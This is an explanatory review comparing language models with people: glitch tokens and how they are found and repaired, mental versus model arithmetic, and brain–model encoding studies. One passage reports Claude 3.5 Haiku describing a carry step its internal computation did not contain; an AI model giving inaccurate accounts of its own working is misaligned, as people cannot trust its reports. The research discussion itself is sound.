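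A person watching a shell game can keep updating a remembered arrangement for as long as the game lasts, because the brain's activity feeds back into itself, but cannot look back at earlier swaps. A transformer in a single pass can look back at every earlier swap, but can make only a limited number of updates in sequence. However, none of these studies tested whether people update the arrangement one swap at a time or combine familiar sequences of swaps into a single move.

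## What do glitch tokens show?

Glitch tokens make a model fail, often bizarrely, at something any literate person can do, whereas the unfamiliar methods that researchers have traced in arithmetic, line breaking and story questions mostly give the answers a person would give. In *SolidGoldMagikarp (plus, prompt generation)*, Rumbelow and Watkins (2023) reported that ChatGPT could not repeat the string " SolidGoldMagikarp" and replied "distribute" instead, probably because the model's vocabulary contained tokens that rarely or never appeared in its training text.

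### A vocabulary built from other text

Developers usually build a tokenizer before they train the model, often from different text. Most current tokenizers use byte-pair encoding, which starts with single bytes or characters and repeatedly merges the two neighboring units that occur together most often. For example, "t" and "h" might merge into "th", which might later merge with "e" into "the". Merging stops when the vocabulary reaches a chosen size, which was 50,257 tokens for GPT-2 and GPT-3. The procedure only counts occurrences, so a string that one website repeats thousands of times can become a token as easily as a common word.

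Readers of Rumbelow and Watkins's post traced " SolidGoldMagikarp" to r/counting, a Reddit forum whose members count upwards, one number per post. The most active members have posted tens or hundreds of thousands of times. The text used to build the tokenizer probably included their usernames, while the more heavily filtered text used to train the model probably left out most of these threads. Willison's *Examples of weird GPT-4 behavior for the string " davidjl"* describes how GPT-4 still misread that string, probably another username from the forum, as "jndl", "jspb" or "JDL".

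Besides the input vector that the embedding step looks up, each token has an output vector, which the model uses to score it as a possible next token. Training adjusts an input vector only when the token appears in the text. If the token never appears, the vector stays near its random starting value, or shrinks towards zero if the developers use weight decay, a steady pull on parameters towards zero. The output side changes at every step. Training lowers the score of each token *v* in proportion to

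*p*(*v*) − *y*(*v*)

where *p*(*v*) is the probability the model gave the token, and *y*(*v*) is 1 if it was the correct next token and 0 otherwise. For a token that is never correct, this difference is always positive, so every step pushes its score down. The model ends up with no useful information about the token when it reads it and a strong tendency never to write it.

### The 2023 discovery

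Rumbelow and Watkins came across these tokens by accident. They were developing a way to generate prompts that lead to a chosen output, and had grouped GPT tokens with similar vectors into clusters. When they looked up the token nearest the center of each cluster, they kept getting the same few strings, such as " TheNitromeFan" and "cloneembedreportprint", which were unrelated to the other tokens in the cluster. They searched for these strings online, found little, and then asked ChatGPT about them.

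ChatGPT repeated " TheNitromeFan" as "182" and " guiActiveUn" as "reception". An older GPT-3 model, davinci-instruct-beta, gave stranger replies. It repeated " DevOnline" as "dog", answered "StreamerBot" with "You're a jerk", and sometimes replied that it couldn't hear the user. When asked to repeat " petertodd", it spelled out "nothing is fair in this world of madness" letter by letter.

The researchers then tested all 50,257 tokens with similar prompts and found 374 that caused problems. They classed 133 of these as "truly weird" and the other 241 as "merely confused". The merely confused tokens were mostly pieces of words that seldom occur alone. For instance, ChatGPT repeated "bsite" as "website".

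The most quoted replies are a selection from many thousands. The model also gave different replies to the same prompt, even at temperature 0, a setting that should always select the highest-scoring token. For " guiActiveUn", it produced "You are not a robot" and "You are a banana" about equally often. Rumbelow and Watkins guess that several continuations had nearly equal scores, so tiny rounding errors decided between them. If so, the wording of any one reply is poor evidence of a stable attitude. However, EleutherAI's *Anomalous tokens reveal the original identities of Instruct models* reports that the odd replies of OpenAI's instruction-following models correlated with those of their base models, so the replies had some pattern, part of which dates from the first stage of training.

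The most informative experiment, from the follow-up post *SolidGoldMagikarp II* (Rumbelow and Watkins, 2023), tested whether three models could copy a new string after seeing a few examples of copying. The table shows how many strings each model copied correctly.

| Model | English words | Nonsense strings | Anomalous tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 82 of 100 | 89 of 100 | 18 of 85 |
| GPT-2 XL | 98 of 100 | 94 of 100 | 43 of 85 |
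| GPT-J | 100 of 100 | 100 of 100 | 17 of 85 |

GPT-J copied every nonsense string, although it had probably never seen most of them. A random string usually reaches the model as several short, familiar tokens, which it can copy one after another. So the problem with " SolidGoldMagikarp" is that it arrives as a single unfamiliar symbol, not that the word itself is unfamiliar.

### How common are they?

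Rumbelow and Watkins found their glitch tokens partly by the position of the tokens' vectors. Position was unreliable, because the glitch tokens lay close to the average of all token vectors in GPT-J but unusually far from it in GPT-2 XL. In *Fishing for Magikarp*, Land and Bartolo (2024) developed a method that works across many models.

For models with separate input and output vectors, they look for very short input vectors, since weight decay shrinks those that training never uses. Some models use the same vectors for both purposes. For these, Land and Bartolo average the vectors of tokens known to be unused, such as placeholders, and measure how far each token's vector *e* points away from this average *u*:

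*C* = 1 − (*e* · *u*) / (|*e*| |*u*|)

A value near 0 means the token looks like an unused one. The next step is to prompt the model to repeat each token in the most suspicious 2% of the vocabulary. A token counts as confirmed if the model always assigns it a probability below 1%.

Land and Bartolo checked the indicators using the open model OLMo, whose developers could supply counts of how often each token occurred in training. The indicators tracked these counts closely, from tokens that never appeared to the most common ones. They also tested nearly the whole vocabulary, and 191 tokens failed. Testing only the suspicious 2% found 175 of those tokens.

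Every model examined had some glitch tokens, typically 0.1–1% of its vocabulary. Models had more of them when their developers reused a tokenizer built for another model.

| Model | Tokenizer | Vocabulary | Confirmed tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL | GPT-2 | 50,257 | 67 |
| GPT-J | GPT-2 | 50,400 | 200 |
| GPT-NeoX 20B | GPT-NeoX | 50,277 | 10 |
| OLMo v1.7 7B | GPT-NeoX | 50,280 | 178 |
| Llama 3 8B | OpenAI's, extended | 128,256 | 556 |
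| Qwen1.5 32B | OpenAI's, extended | 151,646 | 2,450 |

The best comparison is between GPT-NeoX and OLMo, which share a tokenizer. Only GPT-NeoX was trained on the text used to build that tokenizer, and it has far fewer confirmed glitch tokens. This is good evidence that glitch tokens come from a mismatch between the tokenizer's training text and the model's, although the two models differ in more than their training text. Other factors also matter, since Gemma 2B had 3,161 confirmed glitch tokens and Gemma 7B, with the same vocabulary size, had 800.

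### GPT-5 and newer models

Glitch tokens persisted after GPT-3. In September 2025, when asked to repeat the Abkhaz word for "population", GPT-5 responded with a Malayalam word that means "people". OpenAI had recently published the parameters of its two gpt-oss models, which use the same tokenizer as GPT-5, so anyone could look for suspicious tokens in those parameters and try them on GPT-5.

About 936 gpt-oss tokens had very short vectors, which suggests that training never used them. Almost all were reserved markers or bytes that seldom or never occur in text. The more surprising tokens had unusually long vectors, and many were Abkhaz words or Chinese phrases from gambling and adult websites. GPT-5 tried four times to translate each of about 50 such Chinese phrases and name the language. It got 18 right every time and 19 wrong every time. It had apparently seen some of them in training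 and learned little or nothing about others. It is unclear why these tokens have long vectors. *Check Your LLM's Secret Dictionary!* (Miyashita, 2026) used only the output weights of gpt-oss-120b to pick out a Chinese token already known for causing glitches.

Some of the newer failures look different from those of 2023. "People" is close in meaning to "population", so GPT-5 had probably learned roughly what the Abkhaz token means but not how to reproduce it. A table in *GlitchCleaner* (Fan, Li and Li, 2026) includes a similar case, in which DeepSeek-V3, a large Chinese model, spelled "ispiele" as "e-x-i-m-p-l-e". Fan and colleagues do not discuss the string's origin, but it is the end of *Beispiele*, German for "examples".

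### Repairing the tokens

GlitchCleaner adds a small trainable component to the MLPs in some later layers, which switches on only when the input contains a known glitch token. Fan and colleagues trained the component on these tokens and the correct replies. It repaired an average of 86.88% of the tokens that five older models could not repeat, ranging from 69% for Gemma 2B to 95% for Mistral 7B. On newer versions of Llama, Qwen and Mistral with 7 to 8 billion parameters, it repaired 94–98%. Because the component was tested on the same tokens it was trained on, the result mainly shows that a little extra training can make up for what the original training left out.

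In *GlitchPatch*, Tang, Qi and colleagues (2026) left the model unchanged and altered only how its input is split into tokens. For each glitch token, their program tests how well the model handles several sequences of normal tokens that spell the same text. It then substitutes the sequence it chooses wherever the glitch token occurs. In one example, a model took "fortawesome" for a fort-building game, although it knew "fort awesome" as an icon library. After the substitution, it gave the relevant answer, even though the text was the same.

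The researchers tested ten models, including Llama 3.1, Gemma 4 and Qwen3.8. GlitchPatch repaired 85.10% of glitch tokens on average, compared with 70.73% for GlitchCleaner on the same tokens and 58.39% for GlitchEdit, which rewrites the tokens' input vectors. GlitchPatch reduced the average share of glitch tokens in the vocabulary from 14.88% to 2.27%. The initial 14.88% is much higher than Land and Bartolo's figure because the researchers used a broader definition. They counted a token as a glitch if the model failed to repeat it, spell it or count its characters, so many of these tokens may have had plenty of training.

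### Copying a word without seeing its letters

A person looking at "SolidGoldMagikarp" sees 17 familiar letters, while the model receives only the number 43453. A person who didn't know the word would still copy it letter by letter, or at least admit to not recognizing it, so the model's failures can look like signs of an alien process behind human-like text. But the model can learn the token's spelling only indirectly, for example from text that spells the word out or splits it into other tokens. Someone who has only heard a word may likewise know what it means and still misspell it.

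The experiments mostly suggest that glitch token failures come from the input and the training rather than from a strange way of copying. GPT-J could copy arbitrary strings when they were split into familiar tokens, and GlitchPatch made most glitch tokens usable without changing any parameters. The model may well copy as a person does, by going through the parts in order and reproducing each one, but its parts are tokens rather than letters, and it learned little or nothing about some of them in training.

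One of Tang and colleagues' results complicates this account. On three of the models, they replaced each glitch token with its individual characters or bytes, which is roughly what a person sees. This repaired only 48–54% of the tokens, compared with 85–89% for GlitchPatch on the same models. A literate person who could see the letters would have little trouble repeating, spelling or counting them, so supplying the letters is not enough to make the model perform like a person. Lack of practice may explain this result too, because models seldom see ordinary words split into single characters.

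People also make systematic mistakes on unusual inputs, so such mistakes alone don't show that an algorithm is non-human. In the Müller-Lyer illusion, two equal lines seem to differ in length because the arrowheads on one point outwards and those on the other point inwards. The lines still seem to differ after the viewer has measured them. Psychologists usually treat illusions as side effects of processes that work well in ordinary scenes. Glitch tokens cause a different kind of failure, because the model learned little or nothing about them in training.

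The eye's blind spot is a closer parallel. Each retina has a patch without receptors, but people don't notice a hole because the brain fills it in from the surroundings. One reader of the 2023 post asked ChatGPT to repeat "2+5=ertodd" exactly, and it returned "2+5=7". It also changed "a Mechdragon from New Orleans" to "a person from New Orleans". In both cases, ChatGPT seems to have treated the token as a gap and filled it with something that fit the context.

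People can usually discover such a gap if someone points it out. But Land and Bartolo found that OpenAI models older than GPT-4o sometimes replied with the wrong string and then could not tell it apart from the one in the prompt. We would expect this if the model had no usable representation of the original string to compare with its reply.

Tokens also affect comparisons between people and models when there are no glitches. Spelling, counting letters and adding digits in columns all depend on parts of the input that a person sees directly and a model may have to recall or infer. A model that miscounts the letters in a long word may be able to count but lack information that a person has. A fair comparison would give both the same information in a form each has practiced with, which is hard to arrange. But tokens can't explain every strange error. GPT-4 had trouble counting 29 letters but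 not 30 in the same format, which the input alone is unlikely to explain.

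## How do people add, and is the models' method really unlike ours?

Column addition is a written procedure in which people write down every intermediate result. People who add in their heads may do something else, though descriptions of arithmetic in language models often treat column addition as the human method. Psychologists have measured mental addition since at least the early 1970s and have found a mixture of methods, some of which resemble the models' separate paths for the size and the last digit of a sum.

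### Many ways to add 36 and 59

In *Non-adaptive strategy selection in adults with high mathematical anxiety*, Ashkenazi and Najjar (2018) gave 48 college students two-digit sums to solve mentally and classified the methods they used. The table shows how to solve 36 + 59 with each of the four most common methods, and how often students with low and high mathematical anxiety used each one.

| Method | Steps for 36 + 59 | Low anxiety | High anxiety |
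|---|---|---|---|
| Columnar retrieval | 6 + 9 = 15, 30 + 50 = 80, 80 + 15 = 95 | 62% | 51% |
| Rounding both numbers down | 30 + 50 = 80, 6 + 9 = 15, 80 + 15 = 95 | 10% | 8% |
| Rounding the second number up | 36 + 60 = 96, 96 − 1 = 95 | 6% | 8% |
| Picturing the sum written vertically | As on paper | 6% | 16% |

The first two methods differ only in whether the units or the tens come first. In *Children's strategies in complex arithmetic*, Lemaire and Callies also found that adults and schoolchildren split both numbers more often than they split only one.

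The usual contrast with column addition has some basis. Most of the time, people add the tens and the units separately, much as they would on paper, and nothing in Claude 3.5 Haiku's attribution graph corresponds to adding 30 and 50. But people also reached many answers by other methods, and some of these, such as working out 36 + 59 as 36 + 60 − 1, need no carry.

The students were also slower and less accurate than one might expect from the textbook method. On sums with a carry, the low-anxiety group averaged 6.9 seconds and got 78% right, while the high-anxiety group averaged 10.9 seconds and got 73% right.

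A single average can hide this kind of mixture. For 15 years, researchers widely accepted that first and second graders add small numbers by counting up from the larger one, so that 3 + 6 becomes "6, 7, 8, 9", because solution times rose steadily with the smaller number. In *Transitions in Strategy Choices*, Siegler describes his 1987 study, in which he also asked children how they had solved each problem. They reported five methods, and had counted up from the larger number on only 36% of trials. The smaller number explained 86% of the variation in solution times on those trials, but less than 40% on trials with each of the other methods. The average over all trials still fit the old theory, although the theory was wrong. Many findings about language models are also averages over large numbers of sums, so they could hide a similar mixture.

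### Memory or very fast counting?

Claude 3.5 Haiku's lookup feature for 6 + 9 resembles a memorized fact, and most psychologists have assumed that adults know small sums by heart. In 1972, Groen and Parkman found that first graders took about 410 milliseconds longer for each unit of the smaller number, while adults took only about 20 milliseconds longer, which seemed too fast for counting.

In *Finger Tracking Reveals the Covert Stages of Mental Arithmetic*, Pinheiro-Chagas, Dotan and colleagues (2017) looked for the stages between question and answer. Thirty adults moved a finger up a tablet towards a number line from 0 to 10, and a problem appeared once the finger was moving. The finger first headed for the larger number and then veered gradually towards the answer, even when the smaller number came first. In those sums, the larger number began to affect the finger's direction after 390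 milliseconds and the smaller one after 510. The correction took longer as the smaller number increased. The researchers conclude that people move along a mental number line in steps, starting from the larger number. The task may have encouraged this method, since people had to point at a number line.

Thevenot and Barrouillet (2020), in *Are small additions solved by direct retrieval from memory or automated counting procedures?*, likewise defend the theory that adults count through small sums too quickly to notice. If they are right, people who say they remembered the answer may be mistaken. Other psychologists still think adults recall these answers from memory. There is also evidence that adults often use a slower procedure for sums above 10, perhaps by turning 9 + 6 into 10 + 5. The model's lookup feature therefore matches one theory of how people add digits, which may not hold for every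 person or every pair of digits.

People also learn these facts differently. In Siegler's computer simulation of children's arithmetic, a child first works out an answer by counting, and each answer strengthens the association between the problem and that number until it is strong enough to replace the counting. Wrong answers become associated with problems too. Children who work out 8 × 4 by repeated addition sometimes add one 4 too few or too many and get 28 or 36, and adults under time pressure make the same kinds of mistake. A language model adjusts its parameters to predict sums that people have already written down, so its errors don't come from earlier attempts at counting.

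### Rough size and exact digits

People seem to have partly separate systems for exact and approximate arithmetic. In 1999, Dehaene, Spelke and colleagues taught Russian–English bilinguals new sums in one language and tested them in both. The volunteers gave exact answers faster in the language they had trained in, but did equally well in both languages when approximating. According to MIT News, the researchers took this as evidence that people store knowledge of approximate addition independently of language. Brain scans linked exact sums to language areas in the left frontal lobe and approximate sums to the parietal lobes on both sides.

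This is probably the best human parallel to Haiku's two paths. But the experiment asked for either an exact answer or an approximate one. It did not show that people combine a rough estimate with a last digit to get an exact answer, as Haiku does, and the human system for estimates may be too coarse for that. As Dehaene explains in Edge's *What Are Numbers, Really?*, the number sense that humans share with other animals gets less precise as numbers grow. Psychologists describe this with Weber's law:

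σ(*n*) = *w* × *n*

Here σ is the typical error in an estimate of the quantity *n*, and *w* is a person's Weber fraction. Ashkenazi and Najjar measured it by asking their students to compare quantities without numerals, and both groups averaged about 0.36. If the errors for 36 and 59 are independent, the typical error in their sum is

0.36 × √(36² + 59²) ≈ 25

The last digit settles the answer only if the estimate is less than 5 away from 95. With this much noise, that would happen about one time in six, and even with a Weber fraction of 0.15, only 37% of the time.

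People who see numerals can make a better estimate by rounding. But rounding 36 to 40 and 59 to 60 gives 100, which is equally far from 95 and 105, so to choose between them, people would have to remember that they rounded up.

*Number Representations in LLMs* (2025) draws a parallel between models and human perception of number, in which large numbers lie closer together than small ones. The parallel is limited, because GPT-J's representations of the numbers up to 99 fit an almost perfectly straight line, and its small circles separate 94 from 95 just as well as 4 from 5. Under Weber's law, 4 and 5 would be much easier to tell apart than 94 and 95.

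### Whole numbers and separate digits

People choose the larger of two numbers faster when the pair is 42 and 57 than when it is 47 and 62, although both pairs are 15 apart. *Attention allows the SNARC effect to operate on multiple number lines* describes the experiments by Nuerk, Weger and Willmes that established this. The larger number has the larger unit digit in the first pair but the smaller one in the second. The tens are enough to determine which number is larger, yet the units still affect how quickly people respond. People must therefore process the units and the tens at least partly separately.

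Newer theories combine this with the older idea that people treat a number as a single quantity. *Sex Differences in Number Magnitude Processing Strategies Are Mediated by Spatial Navigation* describes a hybrid model in which people process the whole number and its digits at the same time. Haiku similarly represents each number's exact value, approximate size and last digit in parallel.

The resemblance weakens for longer numbers. According to *Length is not all that matters*, people compare four- and six-digit numbers largely from left to right. They take longer when the first differing digit is further right, and their eyes stop moving along the number once they find it. Llama 3 8B showed no such pattern in Levy and Geva's test, but that test measured accuracy instead of time, so the comparison is only suggestive.

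### Odd numbers, even numbers and fives

A sum is even if both numbers are even or both are odd, and otherwise it is odd. Krueger and Hallford reported in 1984 that people reject a false sum faster when the proposed answer breaks this rule. Someone who sees "36 + 59 = 94" may notice that the answer can't be even before working out what it should be. In 1999, Lemaire and Reder found a similar effect for products, and also that people are quick to reject a proposed answer to a multiplication by 5 if it does not end in 0 or 5.

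The circles with periods 2 and 5 in GPT-J and Llama contain the same information. But the psychologists asked people to judge answers, whereas the models use their circles to produce them. This difference may be smaller than it seems, because the Clock algorithm also scores candidate answers, and 94 gets the lowest possible score on the period-2 circle. A person can reject 94 for the same reason, but presumably does so without scoring every other candidate.

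### Are there number circles in the brain?

Researchers have found neurons that respond to particular numbers. Kutter and colleagues recorded from single neurons in epilepsy patients and found some that were most active for one number and less active for neighboring numbers. *Sensorimotor transformation of number in the primate parietal cortex* reports recordings from 247 neurons in monkeys that had to produce a given number. Of these, 85 were selective for number while the monkeys prepared their response.

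Number neurons behave like overlapping detectors along a line. A neuron that represented numbers on a circle with period 10 would instead respond equally to 6, 16 and 26. Experiments on number neurons mostly use numbers below 10, so they could hardly detect this pattern if it existed.

Brains do use repeating codes for space. Grid cells, which help animals keep track of where they are, fire at regularly spaced locations in a hexagonal pattern. Horner, Bisby and colleagues (2016), in *Grid-like Processing of Imagined Navigation*, found a related signal in brain scans of people who moved through a virtual environment or imagined doing so. The signal repeated six times as the direction of movement went through a full circle. *Spatially periodic computation in the entorhinal-hippocampal circuit during navigation* reports a signal that repeated three times in people adjusting an object's form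 to match a prototype.

These results make periodic codes for number biologically plausible, but neither study involved numbers. There seems to be no published evidence that people represent numbers on circles with periods of 2, 5 and 10. For now, these circles are the clearest candidate for a non-human part of the models' method.

### Different mistakes with carrying

Newer models still make mistakes when they add long numbers. *AI-rithmetic* (2026) tested several frontier models of 2025 and found two main kinds of error. In misalignment errors, the model shifted one of the numbers, as if it were written in the wrong columns. In close carry errors, it carried when two digits added up to 9 or failed to carry when they added up to 10. Together, these made up 87.9% of Claude Opus 4.1's errors, 62.9% of GPT-5's and 92.4% of Gemini 2.5 Pro's.

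The close carry errors largely fit a simple model in which each close carry fails independently with probability *p*. A sum with *n* close carries then comes out right with probability

(1 − *p*)^*n*

If *p* were 2%, for example, a sum with ten close carries would be right 82% of the time.

*The Shape of Addition* (2026) offers the explanation that models represent the carry as a continuous quantity and then convert it to a whole number. In 34 + 65, the units add up to 9, or 0.9 of a carry, and a little noise could push this past 1 and turn 99 into 109. In 36 + 59, the units give 1.5, which is safely between 1 and 2. Errors should therefore cluster where the carry value is near a whole number, and they do. The explanation may be specific to addition. When Bolton and colleagues applied it to multiplication, it predicted errors less accurately than a constant error rate did.

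Carrying is hard for people too, but apparently in a different way. *Categorical and continuous*, a study of brain activity during two-digit addition, found that the size of the unit sum drove the effect of carrying. Neth and Payne (2025), in *Decade effects in mental addition*, found that adults add lists of numbers more easily when some of the numbers make round totals. When the volunteers could choose the order, they chose one that took advantage of this.

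If these patterns hold for the same problems, 36 + 54 should be easier for people than 36 + 59, because the units make exactly 10, but harder for a model with a noisy carry. Testing this would be a good way to find out whether people and models carry in the same way. The existing studies don't settle the question because the people added short numbers and the models added long ones.

### How well do people explain their own methods?

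Claude 3.5 Haiku described carrying a 1 when its graph contained no such step. People make comparable mistakes about themselves. In an experiment Nisbett and Wilson described in 1977, shoppers chose the best of four identical pairs of stockings. They strongly favored the pair on the far right, but when asked why, nobody mentioned its position. Nisbett and Wilson argued that people often explain their behavior with plausible theories learned from their culture. Lindsey and colleagues explain Haiku's description in much the same way, except that the model learned its explanation of addition from text.

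People misreport their methods in arithmetic too. Siegler and his student Eric Jenkins gave 4- and 5-year-olds addition problems over about 30 sessions to see when they discovered counting up from the larger number. Some of the children said they had counted from one when they had audibly started from the larger number. Kirk and Ashcraft showed in 2001 that instructions favoring one kind of strategy changed which strategies adults reported. The percentages in Ashkenazi and Najjar's study may be somewhat unreliable for the same reason.

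People's reports of their methods are still informative. In Siegler's 1987 study, the methods children said they used predicted their solution times quite well, and *Individual strategy ratings improve the control for task difficulty effects* found that adults' strategy ratings were the best predictor of their performance. Haiku's explanation has not passed a test like this. A fair test would collect many explanations from a model and check whether they vary with the method it actually used on each sum.

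### One sum, three descriptions

The table compares the school method with the models' methods and with what experiments suggest people do. The entries for models combine findings from Claude 3.5 Haiku, GPT-J and Llama 3.1 8B, and no single model has shown all of them.

| Part of 36 + 59 | School method | Language models | People adding mentally | Do models and people match? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
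| Last digit | 6 + 9 = 15, write 5 | A feature for 6 + 9 leads to "ends in 5" | Usually 6 + 9 = 15, from memory or a fast procedure | Mostly |
| Tens digit | 3 + 5 + 1 = 9 | An estimate of the whole sum, near 92 | Usually 30 + 50 = 80, then 80 + 15 | No |
| Rough size | Plays no part | A path parallel to the last digit | A separate system, with an unclear role in exact sums | Partly |
| Odd or even, multiple of 5 | Plays no part | Circles with periods 2 and 5 | Quick checks on a proposed answer | Same information, different use |
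| Form of the numbers | Digits in columns | A line and several circles | Overall size plus separate digits, with no known circles | Partly |
| Intermediate results | On paper | In activations during one pass | In working memory, over several seconds | No |
| Learning | Instruction | Predicting text | Counting, instruction and practice | No |

The row for intermediate results needs qualification. *The Roles of the Central Executive and Visuospatial Storage in Mental Arithmetic* found that counting, splitting numbers and even retrieving answers all draw on the part of working memory that monitors and updates information. To count from 9 to 13, for example, a person must track both the running total and the number of steps. A model also holds intermediate results, but it can repeat a step like this only by writing out its working, and its method may then be much closer to the one taught in school.

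At a coarse level, the methods match, since both people and models separate the last digit from other information about the sum. The most informative difference is in how they get the tens digit. People usually add the tens and then adjust for the carry, while Haiku relies on its estimate of the whole sum.

### What a fair comparison requires

In *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons*, the cognitive scientist Chaz Firestone (2020) warns against reading too much into strange machine errors. Competence is what a system knows, and performance is what it does when tested. Babies drop their toys as if they knew nothing about gravity, but they stare longer at an object that seems to float than at one resting on a surface. They apparently know that unsupported objects fall, but their poor motor control hides this knowledge. Firestone draws three rules from research on image recognition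 that also apply to arithmetic.

One way to compare people and machines is to give the machines human limits. Researchers can alter a picture of a cat so that a network labels it a dog, though people see no change. When one team required the alteration to work on networks that processed the picture through a simulated human retina, the altered cat looked doglike to people too. For addition, a researcher could let a model read each digit only once, as a person hears a sum read aloud, and see whether its mistakes become more like people's.

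Researchers can also do the reverse and test people under the machine's limits. Some image-recognition networks confidently label meaningless patterns as familiar objects, such as a crossword puzzle. These networks have to pick a label from a fixed list. When Zhou and Firestone gave people the same kind of choice, people agreed with the networks more often than chance would predict. To match a language model's single pass in addition, researchers would show people 36 + 59 briefly and ask for an immediate answer, instead of allowing the roughly seven seconds that Ashkenazi and Najjar's students took.

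Firestone's other rule is to adapt the task to each system, even if the materials differ. One study found that people's ability to recognize a cropped image drops sharply at a certain size, while networks' accuracy declines gradually. But the researchers had chosen the crops to suit people, and the networks' accuracy also dropped sharply when tested with crops that suited them. In arithmetic, following this rule might mean giving people digits and models familiar tokens.

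Fair tests can also confirm a difference. Firestone describes networks that learned to tell whether one shape enclosed another but were near chance at telling whether two shapes were the same. Neither the networks' visual acuity nor their choice of labels explained the failure, so a real difference in ability was more likely. The equivalent in arithmetic would be a model that kept giving answers off by exactly 10 under conditions in which people did not.

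Human accuracy needs to be measured too. *The Comparative Psychology of Artificial Intelligence* uses the term "anthropofabulation" for scoring machines against an inflated idea of human ability. GPT-J's 80.5% on two-digit sums looks poor compared with an adult who never makes mistakes, but it is within the range of students, who got 73 to 84% right depending on the group and the kind of sum. Cowley, Natter and colleagues (2022) propose *A framework for rigorous evaluation of human performance* for studies that compare people with machine learning systems.

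Similar accuracy would not show a similar method, so researchers also need to compare which sums each gets wrong. Suppose a person gets a proportion *p* of a set of sums right and a model gets *q* right. If their mistakes are unrelated, they will both be right or both be wrong on a proportion

*e* = *p* *q* + (1 − *p*)(1 − *q*)

With *p* = 0.78 and *q* = 0.80, this is 67%. If they actually agree on a proportion *o*, a standard measure of how far their mistakes coincide is

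κ = (*o* − *e*) / (1 − *e*)

which is 0 for unrelated mistakes and 1 for perfect agreement. Agreement on 80% of the sums would give a κ of about 0.4. Even that could come from features of the problems instead of a shared method, since long sums with many carries are hard for almost any system that uses base-10 numerals. The researchers would have to compare sums of equal length and with the same number of carries, such as 36 + 54 and 36 + 59.

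## Do model activations resemble human brain activity, and what does that prove?

When a person and a language model process the same story, researchers can use the model's activations to predict part of the person's brain activity. In the early 2020s, some neuroscientists concluded that models and brains share basic principles of language processing. Other researchers then found that sentence length, sentence position and the meanings of single words account for most of the best-known result. Part of the resemblance holds up under stricter tests, but it is mainly evidence that models and brains represent similar information, and two systems can do that while using different algorithms.

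Most of the evidence comes from two kinds of recording. Functional MRI (fMRI) tracks blood oxygen in small blocks of brain tissue called voxels. It covers the whole brain but typically takes one image every two seconds, and a speaker can say several words in that time. Electrocorticography (ECoG) uses electrodes on the surface of the brain. It detects changes within a fraction of a second, but it covers only the areas where surgeons placed electrodes for medical reasons, usually in epilepsy patients.

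### Two ways to compare a model with a brain

An encoding model is a formula that predicts brain responses from a model's activations. Researchers give people and the model the same text, then fit a weighted sum of the activations to the responses of each voxel or electrode:

*y* = *Xb* + *e*

Here *y* lists the responses to each sentence, *X* has one row of activations per sentence, *b* holds the weights, and *e* is whatever the weights fail to predict. One layer of GPT-2 XL has 1,600 activations per token, while a widely used fMRI experiment has only 384 sentences, so unrestricted weights could fit even random responses perfectly. Researchers therefore usually choose the weights that minimize

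|*y* − *Xb*|² + λ|*b*|²

where λ sets the penalty for large weights. They then predict the responses to sentences they left out of the fitting, and correlate these predictions with the measured responses. The result is often called a brain score.

Suppose a model has only two activations, and the formula fitted to one voxel predicts its response as the first activation plus twice the second. Four new sentences have the activations (1, 0), (0, 1), (1, 1) and (2, 1), so the predicted responses are 1, 2, 3 and 4. If the scanner measures 2, 1, 4 and 3, the correlation between the predicted and measured responses is 0.6.

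Representational similarity analysis needs no fitted weights. Researchers measure how far apart each pair of sentences is in the model's activations and in the brain's responses, then correlate the two lists of distances. Here is an example with invented distances for "The dog chased a cat", "The puppy ran after a kitten" and "The bank raised its rates":

| Pair | Distance in the model | Distance in the brain |
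|---|---|---|
| Dog and puppy | 1 | 2 |
| Dog and bank | 5 | 8 |
| Puppy and bank | 6 | 7 |

The correlation is 0.94 because both systems put the animal sentences close together and the bank sentence far from them. This method works even if no unit in the model corresponds to any particular voxel.

Neither measure can be expected to reach 1, because a brain responds slightly differently each time it receives the same sentence. Researchers estimate how much of the response is repeatable, sometimes by playing the same text several times, and call the highest achievable correlation the noise ceiling. *Low-Rank Tensor Encoding Models Decompose Natural Speech Comprehension Processes* used five repetitions of one story. Many papers then divide the brain score by the ceiling, which can make a modest correlation look very large. If the ceiling is 0.32, a normalized score of 100% means a correlation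 of 0.32, and the model accounts for about a tenth of the variation in the recorded signal.

### Early claims of shared principles

That ceiling of 0.32 comes from *The neural architecture of language* (Schrimpf, Blank and colleagues, 2021), the most influential study in the field. It compared 43 language models with three sets of recordings: fMRI from people reading short passages, ECoG from people reading single sentences, and fMRI from people listening to stories. GPT-2 XL did best overall, reaching nearly 100% of the ceiling for the passages and the sentences, and 32% for the stories. The ceiling for the stories was 0.20, so the correlation was only about 0.06.

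Models that predicted the next word better also had higher brain scores (*r* = 0.44), but performance on other language tasks did not correlate with brain scores. Even models with random parameters scored well above chance. Schrimpf and colleagues concluded that prediction fundamentally shapes how the brain understands language, and that a model's architecture contributes substantially to its score.

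*Shared computational principles for language processing in humans and deep language models* (Goldstein, Zada and colleagues, 2022) made a more detailed case for prediction. The researchers asked 50 people to guess each of the 5,113 words in a podcast from the words before it. People were right 28% of the time, and the words that were easier for them to predict also tended to be easier for GPT-2 (*r* = 0.79). Nine epilepsy patients then listened to the podcast without guessing. The researchers used vectors representing each word's meaning to predict, better than chance, the activity at 160 selected electrodes up to 800 milliseconds before the word began. They concluded that brains, like language models, constantly predict the next word, register how surprising it is when it arrives, and represent words in context.

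*Stimulus dependencies—rather than next-word prediction—can explain pre-onset brain encoding* argues that relationships between neighboring words can also account for the brain activity before a word. A response to "peanut butter and" contains information about "jelly" even if the listener predicts nothing. Goldstein and colleagues had partly allowed for this, since their result held after they removed information about the immediately preceding word, but a word is also related to earlier words.

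In *Predictive Coding or Just Feature Discovery?*, Antonello and Huth suggest a more general alternative, that learning to predict text leads a model to features the brain also uses, whatever the brain's own objective is. On that view, a good fit between model activations and brain activity is no evidence that the brain learns or works by prediction. Even the 2022 paper, which proposes shared principles, says that the internal mechanisms for processing words "are not the same" in brains and models, so it does not claim that their algorithms are identical.

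### Larger models and later layers

More recent ECoG studies have examined how the fit depends on a model's size and layers. In *Larger language models better align with neural representations of natural language*, Hong, Wang and colleagues (2026) recorded brain activity in 10 epilepsy patients as they listened to the same half-hour podcast, and analyzed 160 electrodes where activity responded to language. They compared models from four families, ranging from 82 million to 70 billion parameters. Larger models predicted brain activity better, and each doubling of parameters improved the predictions by roughly the same amount.

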